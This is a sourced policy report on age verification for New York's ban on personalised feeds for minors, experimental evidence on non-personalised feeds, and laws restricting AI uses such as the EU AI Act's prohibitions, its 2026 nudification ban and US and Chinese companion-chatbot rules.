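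Platforms can offer several age-check methods one after another, and New York's attorney general assumed that they would want to, since they earn more from adults with personalised feeds. Rescorla and Cooper doubted this because each extra method costs money and adds complexity. They proposed a cap on the share of adults whom none of a platform's methods recognises as adults. Summaries of the final rules mention tests of how many adults a method wrongly rejects, but no such cap.

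The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The NYC Health Department worried about large differences in error rates by sex and ethnicity. California's draft would require companies to take reasonable measures against such differences.

### How children avoid the checks

The simplest way around an age rule is to enter a false date of birth. On 29 April 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta has no effective control to catch children who enter a false birth date when they open an account. Anyone who wants to report an underage user may need seven clicks to reach the form, and often nothing is done and the child keeps using the app.

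The Commission cites evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Instagram, Facebook or both. It does not specify in its announcement whether this group includes toddlers. If it does, the share among 11- and 12-year-olds must be far higher.

The German consumer federation vzbv tested Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between 13 March and 1 June 2026, using accounts for fictitious 13-year-olds. None of the five verified the age its testers entered, according to vzbv's *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), and all of them opened on a personalised feed. The accounts never claimed to be adults, so the test doesn't show whether a platform would have caught a 13-year-old claiming to be 20.

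In a 2025 test by the think tank Interface, a simulated 14-year-old could open an account with a false date of birth on every major platform studied, according to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* (2026). Meta has said that it uses AI to detect users who lie about their age, and that in internal tests it stopped 96% of teenagers who tried to change their age on Instagram from under 18 to over 18. That figure excludes teenagers who claimed to be adults when they signed up.

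Children can also try to get around the checks by giving parental consent themselves. In the German test, TikTok let the 13-year-old's account choose the role of "parent" in its family controls, though vzbv did not link it to another child's account. New York and California require a consent method reasonably likely to reach a real parent, which should stop simple attempts like this.

Stricter national rules have led platforms to close many accounts, but there is little evidence about who evades the rules. Australia banned social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025, and platforms closed 4.7 million accounts as a result, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709* (2026). This shows that platforms can find many young users when a law requires it. However, many of those users had probably given their real age, and one child may have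 held several accounts. The total also doesn't show how many children kept an account or opened a new one.

State laws are also weak because a user can appear to be somewhere else by using a virtual private network (VPN). If Lena's phone seems to be in New Jersey, the app may not apply New York's rules. Rescorla and Cooper mention early evidence that such techniques may already be common in US states that require age checks. They warn that a 98% detection requirement could push platforms to collect precise location data from everyone. California's draft would make companies consider the location data they already collect for purposes such as marketing.

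### A worked example

Suppose an app has a million users in New York, of whom 100,000 are minors. All the rates below are invented.

If the app relies on the age users give, and half of the minors claim to be adults, those 50,000 minors keep the personalised feed and no adult loses it.

Now suppose the app checks everyone's age. One minor in ten, or 10,000, avoids the check with a VPN or an older friend's help. The check wrongly passes 5% of the other 90,000 minors, or 4,500, and wrongly refuses 10% of the 900,000 adults, or 90,000.

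The app then offers a second method to everyone the first one refused. It correctly identifies 80% of the refused adults, so only 18,000 still lack the feed. But the 85,500 refused minors can try again, and if the second method also passes 5% of them, another 4,275 get through.

| How the app determines age | Minors who keep the personalised feed | Adults who lose it |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the stated age | 50,000 | 0 |
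| It uses one check | 14,500 | 90,000 |
| It adds a second check for those who fail | 18,775 | 18,000 |

The 5% error rate is realistic for New York. If the minors were spread evenly over the ages 13 to 17, the state's limits would allow a method to let through 5,600 of the 100,000, including 4,600 who are 16 or 17. But the limits apply to each method separately, so an app that offers several methods can let through more minors than any one limit allows. The limits also don't cover the 10,000 minors who never took the check.

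The example assumes that every adult cooperates. If 5% of adults refused any check, 45,000 people would go without the personalised feed for that reason. The total would be 62,100, slightly less than the sum of refusals and errors in the original example, because some of those who refused would have failed the check anyway. More adults would then lose the feed by refusing than through error. They would keep their accounts and could still see posts from accounts they follow, but a law meant for children would restrict their feeds too.

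### Privacy

NetChoice sued Vermont in November 2026 over a law that requires "proportionate" age assurance. It argued that the law would push websites to collect sensitive information from all users, not just minors. It also argued that the law neither defines the standard nor protects companies that choose one method over another (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on similar grounds to California's AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds for under-16s, in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026).

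Critics are right that the app in the example has to check 900,000 adults to find 100,000 minors. Regulators answer that they limit what companies may do with the data. New York's attorney general said that companies may use existing methods if these are effective and protect users' data, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) praised New York's final rules for making companies minimise the personal information they collect and keep. Support from the privacy group EPIC (2026) is more telling. It applauded California's draft as protective of both privacy and speech.

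These safeguards still depend on companies deleting what they promise to delete. Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce that dependence by letting users prove cryptographically that they are over 18 without revealing their identity or exact age. Rescorla and Cooper wanted New York to require the technique once phones widely support it. In April 2026 the EU presented an age verification app that uses the technique, but security researchers quickly showed how to bypass the app, The Next Web reports. Even a valid proof would show only that an adult's credential is on the phone, not that an adult is using the phone.

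Another way to protect privacy is to check only users who ask for an addictive feed, as EPIC proposed for New York. If 40% of the adults in the example asked for the feed, the app would check 360,000 adults instead of 900,000. Fewer adults would avoid the check if the app urged everyone to ask for the feed.

### Free speech

In late November 2026, NetChoice also sued New York, arguing that the SAFE for Kids Act violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026). It asked a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect in January (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

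Courts have become more willing to accept age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornographic websites, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. In the Techdirt blog post *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, Masnick (2026) criticises the Ohio ruling for relying on selected horror stories about social media and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated.

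New York's check is easier to defend than those on pornographic sites because adults who refuse it can still reach the same posts by other means. But it is also harder to defend because, while states may keep pornography from minors, the climbing videos in Lena's feed are lawful for her to watch, and her parents may not object to them. The Ninth Circuit thought it too early to judge California's age checks in 2025, but courts will have less reason to wait once companies have to start checking in January.

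## How many people switch off personalisation, and what happens when they do?

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people in the EU or China have switched off personalisation. Researchers know more about what happens to people who go without it, because several teams have run experiments. So far, people in these experiments have used the platforms less, results are mixed on whether they see better content, and no team has measured a gain in wellbeing.

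### How many people use the switch?

No company, court or regulator appears to have published a figure for how many people use the EU's non-profiling option. In August 2025, two years after the first platforms had to offer it, the European Commission invited bids for research on how people interact with recommender systems. According to the call for tender, quoted by Fabbri, the Commission wanted to learn "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including how often they switch to a feed without profiling. The Commission would probably not have asked if it already had reliable figures.

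There seems to be no figure for how many people switch off personalisation in China either, and the registration of the Peking University trial on Douyin doesn't include one. Fabbri's doctoral thesis is about how people use feed controls on a purpose-built short-video platform. Participants got a walk-through of each control, so the results can't show how many people would find a similar switch on TikTok by themselves.

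The remaining evidence is indirect. In October and November 2022, around the time the EU adopted the DSA, researchers asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US which kind of feed they would choose. According to *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), 37.8% wanted recommendations based on what they had watched or read before, 18.1% wanted recommendations based on the choices of similar users, and 19.4% wanted no personalisation. The other 24.7% didn't know. Excluding the undecided, 25.7% wanted no personalisation. People in Germany, the only EU country surveyed, were the most inclined to refuse it.

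The true figure could be higher, because the researchers described the non-personalised feed as content "presented randomly", which sounds worse than the chronological or popular feeds that platforms offer. It could also be lower, because ticking a box in a survey is easier than finding TikTok's well-hidden switch. The second effect is probably larger, and the researchers warn that people may not do what they say they would.

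The survey also indicates who would refuse personalisation. The odds of refusing fell by more than half for each extra point on a five-point scale of approval of recommendations. People who knew more about recommender systems or worried more about privacy were more likely to refuse, but seeing social media as harmful made no measurable difference. The odds rose by about 2% with each year of age and were slightly lower among people who used social media on more days of the week. An opt-out may therefore do least for the young, heavy users that rules on addictive design aim to protect.

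Actual behaviour on X suggests a similar share. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked active American users in July 2023 which feed they were using. They found that 24% used the chronological Following feed and 76% used the default algorithmic For You feed. The chronological group was slightly older and better educated, and used X a little more often, which fits poorly with the survey's finding on heavy users.

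X shows the two feeds side by side, so 24% is probably near the upper end of use for a prominent switch. Most opt-outs are harder to find, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found use below 2% for many safety features aimed at minors. A plausible guess is that a few per cent of users would use a hidden opt-out.

Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram have remembered a user's choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in Belgium. Meta could easily compare the two countries to measure how much the design of a switch affects its use, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

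### Does switching off personalisation cut use?

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta let a team of academics change users' feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed while the others kept the normal one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

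People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked, commented and reshared less. Dean Eckles, a researcher who used to work for Facebook, notes in Statistical Modeling's *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that time on Facebook fell by 21%. Time on Instagram fell by about 11%.

Eckles had predicted a fall of 8% on Facebook, whereas a week-long internal test in 2018 had found a drop of only about 3%. Eckles suspects that the effect builds up over months, because people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and comments, and then log in even less. If so, short tests understate the effect of a lasting change.

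People with the chronological feed spent some of the time they saved on other apps with personalised feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or 2.19 and 5.63 extra hours over the whole study. Together that is about five minutes a day.

On X, the size of the effect depended on whether people were turning the algorithmic feed on or off. Gauthier and colleagues, working without the company's help, paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some participants had been using the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the team could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

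Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it. Turning it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could not be reliably distinguished from zero. The Facebook result looks much larger, but Meta measured time directly, while Gauthier and colleagues relied on what participants reported. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which describes a separate experiment on Twitter, also found that people used the site more and engaged with more tweets on the algorithmic timeline.

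The most dramatic losses come from shopping. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, worked with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba to simulate a law against personalisation. The experiment covered 555,800 customers. For half of them, according to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), the home page stopped using personal data such as demographics and past clicks and purchases. The share of recommendations that customers clicked on fell by 75.3%, and the number of transactions fell by 86%. CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun works, breaks down the other results by type of seller:

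| Change without personal data | All sellers | Small and medium-sized sellers | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | −33.6% | −54% | −27% |
| Value of sales | −81.1% | −90% | −79% |

The 81% fall in purchases most likely covers only those made through the home page recommendations, since customers could still search for products. Three of the five researchers worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that such laws are costly, although a randomised design leaves less room for bias than a survey.

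CKGSB also reports that Alibaba's home page recommended about four million different products to customers with personalisation, but only roughly 280,000 to those without it, and that 1,000 products, all from leading brands, filled nine in every ten of the slots shown to the second group. This supports the warning about small sellers that Amazon gave the EU's General Court. But the DSA only requires platforms to offer an option without personalisation, so small sellers would lose sales only among customers who choose it.

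Removing personalisation doesn't always cause losses as large as Alibaba's. *The Editor and the Algorithm* compared a personalised slot on a news site's home page with a version chosen by human editors. The personalised slot got only about 4% more clicks, and the algorithm did worse than the editors when it had little data about a reader. News readers share more interests than shoppers do, since many people want the day's main story but few want the same pair of shoes. Results also depend on the quality of the replacement, and a platform that lost its personalised feed for good would have a strong reason to improve the alternative.

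The effect of an opt-out on total use also depends on how many people use it. If 5% of Facebook's users switched permanently to the chronological feed and each spent 21% less time on Facebook, total time on Facebook would fall by about 1%, assuming they had been average users before. If 19.4% switched, the same share as refused personalisation in the six-country survey, it would fall by about 4%. A ban that reached every minor in New York would have a much greater effect on minors' use, even if each reacted exactly like the Facebook volunteers.

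### Does it improve what people see?

On Facebook, the chronological feed almost halved the share of uncivil content, according to Iyer, but increased the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Those sources made up about 2.6% of the normal feed, so the increase was small in absolute terms. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%, but sources from the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, and politically mixed sources filled the gap. People saw more political content on both Facebook and Instagram.

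Iyer and Schroeder (2023) explain in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that a chronological feed on Facebook can be poor because it includes posts from every page and group a person has joined. Without ranking, nothing limits accounts that post constantly. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Facebook for more than four years, and Schroeder argue that a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. The Meta experiment therefore tested just one kind of chronological feed, and an app can make its own better or worse by changing which posts it includes.

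The results for X are different, partly because more of its content is about politics and news. Several hundred participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
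| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Someone who switches to the chronological feed would see more than twice the share of posts from news organisations, and fewer viral posts and posts from activists. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, people also saw more tweets with news links on the chronological timeline. Whether these changes are an improvement depends on what a person wants from X, but lawmakers who worry about outrage and misinformation would probably welcome them.

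*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* found that people were about as satisfied with Twitter on the chronological timeline (3.23 on average) as on the algorithmic one (3.21). Their satisfaction was significantly higher, at 3.38, when the researchers were only observing them. Perhaps people don't like being told which feed to use.

Recommendations also shape the chronological feed over time, because they influence whom people follow, as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) points out. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect by switching some users of the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then comparing the two groups' chronological feeds. The feeds of those who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, because those users had started following more of them. Lena's feed would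 still reflect her app's recommendations after New York's ban takes effect, because she would keep following the accounts it had suggested.

### Does it improve people's lives?

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political attitudes after three months on the chronological feed. Their measures included polarisation on political issues, hostility towards the other party's supporters and political knowledge. Eckles points out that knowledge of the news fell slightly, by 0.035 standard deviations, in the unweighted results. The main results, weighted to represent American users more broadly, show no significant loss.

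*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same project. Changing the feeds of consenting users for a few months cut what they saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, but had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

In the X experiment, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions by about 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current news. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither group changed its party loyalties.

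A good explanation for this is that users who had followed conservative activists they met through the algorithm went on seeing them after turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues concede another possible explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ in ways the survey missed, such as wanting more control. They also stress that the results describe one platform at one time, and that the owner's preferences may affect what the algorithm promotes.

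Wellbeing did not change measurably. Among people who turned the algorithm off, an index of low wellbeing rose by 0.01 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is consistent with an improvement of up to about 0.03. People who deactivated Facebook for a month in 2018 reported an improvement of only about 0.09. If the benefit grew in proportion to the time saved, a 21% cut in use would improve wellbeing by about 0.02, too little for the X experiment to detect. These results suggest that turning off the algorithm on X did not make adults much happier, though it might have made them slightly happier.

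General questions about life satisfaction may also be the wrong measure. Iyer and Schroeder cite an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on wellbeing. The company's researchers concluded that they should instead ask people about specific bad experiences with content, which could add up over time.

An experiment on X measured feelings much closer to the time people used the feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes up or down participants' feeds. When such posts appeared less often, participants' anger while using the feed fell by about 5 points and their sadness by almost 4. Both rose by similar amounts when the posts appeared more often. The effects had faded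 by the end of the experiment, and the number of daily sessions did not change. Changing how a feed ranks posts can therefore affect people's mood without reducing how often they use it. Such a change is closer to what the Commission wants from TikTok and Meta than letting users switch off personalisation.

Averages can also hide large benefits to the people the laws are meant to help. Suppose 2% of users, like Ines with her weight-loss videos, gain half a standard deviation of wellbeing from leaving the personalised feed, and nobody else gains anything. The average gain would be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for the X experiment to detect. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably how effects differ between groups.

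No published experiment appears to have tested TikTok's non-personalised feed, though researchers have studied the personalised one. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You*, for example, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much agency users have in it. The gap is awkward for lawmakers because results from Facebook and X may not carry over to TikTok. Chronological feeds on Facebook and X rely on accounts that people follow, while TikTok's option fills the For You page with popular videos.

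No experiment appears to have taken personalised feeds away from minors. The adults in the X experiment were about 50 on average, and the Facebook and Instagram study included nobody under 18. New York and California have therefore banned personalised feeds for teenagers without direct evidence of what happens when teenagers lose them. The lack of evidence does not mean the bans will fail, and such an experiment would be hard to run without the platforms' help.

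### Why a rule for everyone could work differently

People who volunteer for these experiments differ from typical users. In the Meta project's experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation took part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American who uses it monthly. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and expect smaller effects among occasional users. The Alibaba team avoided this problem by choosing customers at random, but few teenagers use a shopping site the way they use TikTok, so its results may not apply to them.

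In experiments on individuals, the participants' friends also keep their normal feeds and go on posting, liking and commenting as before. Under a rule for a whole age group, Lena's classmates would lose the personalised feed when she did. If they posted less, she would have less to see and fewer replies to come back for.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *d* be the percentage by which a person's use falls because of that person's own feed, and let *b* be the further fall for each one-point drop in friends' use. If everyone changes feeds together, the total fall *y* satisfies

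*y* = *d* + *b* × *y*, so *y* = *d* / (1 − *b*)

If *d* is 21%, as in the Facebook result, and *b* is 0.3 (an invented number), use would fall by 30% instead of 21%. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only *d*, so it would miss the other 9 percentage points.

Other results of a general rule could have the opposite effect. People who disliked their chronological Facebook feed could move to TikTok, but a New York teenager would find every large platform under the same rule. Teenagers might instead spend the time on private messages, games or streaming services, which the law doesn't cover, or on sleep. Creators would also adapt. Today they write posts that the algorithm rewards, and those posts also reach people on chronological feeds. If the algorithm disappeared for a whole age group, creators who want teenage viewers might post more often to stay at the top of chronological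 feeds.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model instead of an experiment to estimate what would happen if all users had a chronological feed. In the simulation, engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but rises in about a third of the months. Attention also spreads more evenly over the accounts that people already follow. The model lets users see only accounts they have retweeted before, so it can't show what they would miss by never discovering new ones.

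Turning the algorithm off may not have the same effect as never having had it. When X users in an experiment turned the algorithm off, neither their political attitudes nor the kinds of accounts they followed changed. Turning it on did have political effects, compared with staying on the chronological feed. People who opt out resemble the users who turned the algorithm off, while a 13-year-old who joins an app in New York after January 2027 and never gets a parent's consent is closer to those who stayed on the chronological feed. A ban that applies from the first day might therefore prevent effects that switching off later would not undo. The analogy is loose, because the X users had chosen their chronological feed and were decades older.

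Researchers could use New York's ban to study the effects of losing the personalised feed by comparing 17-year-olds, who will lose it unless a parent consents, with 18-year-olds, who can keep it. The comparison will be imprecise because age checks will misclassify some people in both age groups. Researchers would also need data that only the platforms hold.

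## Which AI capabilities have governments prohibited or been asked to prohibit?

Governments have prohibited very few AI capabilities outright. Most rules in force restrict particular uses of AI, such as reading employees' emotions, or require safeguards on systems that could do serious harm. Campaigners have asked for more, including a ban on developing "superintelligence", but no government appears to have adopted one.

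### Forbidding a use and forbidding a capability

A ban on a use limits what people may do with a system and leaves the system itself legal. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but the same ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' emotions. The same software could analyse both people on a call, so an inspector could not tell from the software alone whether the call centre is breaking the law.

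A capability prohibition forbids building or offering a system that can do a specified thing, even if nobody uses it that way. Inspectors can test the system itself. A single successful test proves that the system has the ability, but they can't rule the ability out after a hundred failed tests, because another prompt might work. Such a ban can prevent harm, but it also blocks legitimate uses of the same ability. For example, a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's network could help the hospital or an attacker.

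Many laws fall between the two. Some forbid a technique, such as collecting images of faces from the internet, or an effect on people, such as emotional dependence. Others allow a risky system only with safeguards.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025. In 2026, the EU added the prohibition in the last row of this table.

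| Practice | What makes it illegal | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | A technique that distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Persuasion that does not meet this test |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship | The same effect on people | Conduct that does not meet this test |
| Social scoring | Using a score to treat people badly in an unrelated context or disproportionately | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
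| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Relying only on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Building facial recognition databases | Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions | Use at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
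| Identifying people remotely in public, in real time | Use for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims, imminent threats, suspects of listed serious crimes |
| Sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | The system's purpose, or a foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Consent for images of adults, and lawful work such as criminal investigations |

The first two bans are hard to enforce because an authority has to show both that the system distorted people's behaviour and that significant harm followed or was likely. One example in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, is a game that analyses how each child plays and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

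The Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. It also applies to "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use the systems. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, as are systems developed only for scientific research.

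National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone can complain to them. None appears to have announced a fine by early December 2026, although fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One early dispute arose after Hungary let police use facial recognition, in March 2025, to identify people at banned Pride events. Article 5 covers such identification only when it is "real-time", so its legality depends partly on how soon after an event the police compare the photographs.

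### The 2026 ban on "nudification"

The EU's 2026 amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced it in its negotiating position of March 2026, and the Parliament included an equivalent ban at the same time. The Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

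The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans apps whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. A member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. For general image generators, the regulation prohibits a company from offering a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A generator that could produce these images therefore remains legal if its safeguards are good enough.

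According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability, so it regulates the release and use of a system more than the ability itself. This makes sense because an image model needs much of the same ability to draw a human body for a medical textbook.

The safeguards may include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the images, whereas the preamble also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose a hypothetical filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one image, and a million attempts by all users would produce about 10,000. The law does not specify whether 99% is enough, but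 it requires companies to correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

Breaches should be easier to detect than breaches of most older bans, because an inspector can type prompts into the system and see what it produces. Testing for child abuse material is normally a crime, but according to the preamble, national law may allow such tests. Models that anyone can download are harder to control, since the developer cannot recall copies. The ban covers outputs that need no "significant technical modification". A developer would therefore probably not be liable if someone else retrained its model to produce nude images, but a person who then offered the altered version would be.

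The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system to make such material. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer under the Act, so the ban may not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, though criminal law can still apply.

### Companion chatbots and human-like AI

Legislators in the US and China have also restricted companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can act as a friend or partner. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that 11 US states had chatbot laws by June 2026, most with broadly similar rules on safety, minors and disclosing that the user is talking to an AI. The table covers the main rules in California, the leading bill in Congress and China's national rules.

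| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What it exempts | How a breach could come to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Running a companion chatbot without a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Chatbot operators | Customer service bots, among others | Complaints and lawsuits | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Serving minors without time limits, mental health resources and a safety plan | Chatbot operators | Adult users, from the limits for minors | Parents' complaints and lawsuits | Signed 10 September 2026 |
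| California SB 867 | Toys with companion chatbots, for children under 16 | The toy industry | Toys without such chatbots | Inspecting or buying the toy | Signed 10 September 2026, runs until 2031 |
| GUARD Act (US Congress) | AI companions for under-18s, and chatbots that engage minors in sexual conduct | AI companies | Adults, from the companion ban | Age checks and criminal investigations | Passed a Senate committee on 30 April 2026 |
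| China's measures on human-like AI | Virtual partners and relatives for minors, and encouraging emotional dependence in anyone | Providers serving the public in China | Customer service, work, education and research tools without ongoing emotional interaction | Safety assessments, app store checks and complaints | In force since 15 July 2026 |

California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots partly by their capabilities, covering systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Washington's law has a similar definition and, like Oregon's, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). These laws impose extra duties on products with this capability but do not prohibit it.

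This kind of definition can cover products not designed as companions. For example, an AI assistant that a student uses for maths homework may meet California's definition if it can also comfort her after an argument with a friend. China's rules instead depend on whether the service provides ongoing emotional interaction. A study app would be exempt, but it might lose the exemption if it began having ongoing emotional conversations with pupils.

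In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The Senate had already narrowed the bill to the most serious harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

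Newsom's objection is plausible because developers know that almost any chatbot built on a large language model can produce harmful text in response to some prompt. Supporters could answer that a company should not offer a chatbot to children if it cannot rule out harmful conversations. The EU's ban on nudification suggests a compromise, since it depends on whether the harmful output is reproducible and whether the safeguards are adequate.

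A year later, Newsom signed a different kind of law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the law combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. But company support is not always a sign of a good compromise. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that exempts some of their key products.

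The same day, Newsom signed the moratorium on chatbot toys. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that manufacturers have no reason to compete on safety, because the bill bans toys with good filters and parental controls along with those that have no safeguards. This objection would be stronger against a permanent ban, since a company that hopes to sell toys in 2031 still has some reason to develop safer ones. Legislators may also find it easier to end a moratorium than to ban a toy that is already popular.

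The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than most state laws by banning AI companions for everyone under 18. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, the committee approved the bill unanimously while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched. Its supporters think chatbots made to form emotional bonds are inherently dangerous, so a warning or a time limit would not be enough.

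ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, criticises the bill in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) because it would cover chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support, some of which serve as tutors or coaches. ITIF also objects to the age checks and the lack of any role for parents. Ambrose (2026), also of ITIF, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy ineffective approaches from social media law, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. The GUARD Act was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June. In August, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, another Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots that differ from a package the House has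 passed.

China already has a narrower version of the GUARD Act's ban. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, even with a parent's consent, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that they have done so.

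Inspectors can easily check the requirement that an app display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but the rules against catering to users "excessively" or damaging their real relationships are very vague and much harder to check. The rules also forbid content that endangers "national security, honor, and interests", so they control political speech as well as emotional manipulation. Most fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

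### Calls to prohibit capabilities outright

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI should never cross, with robust enforcement. They did not specify the limits, but the organisers suggested examples. One would restrict how AI is used, by forbidding anyone to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Another would restrict capabilities, by forbidding the development or deployment of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

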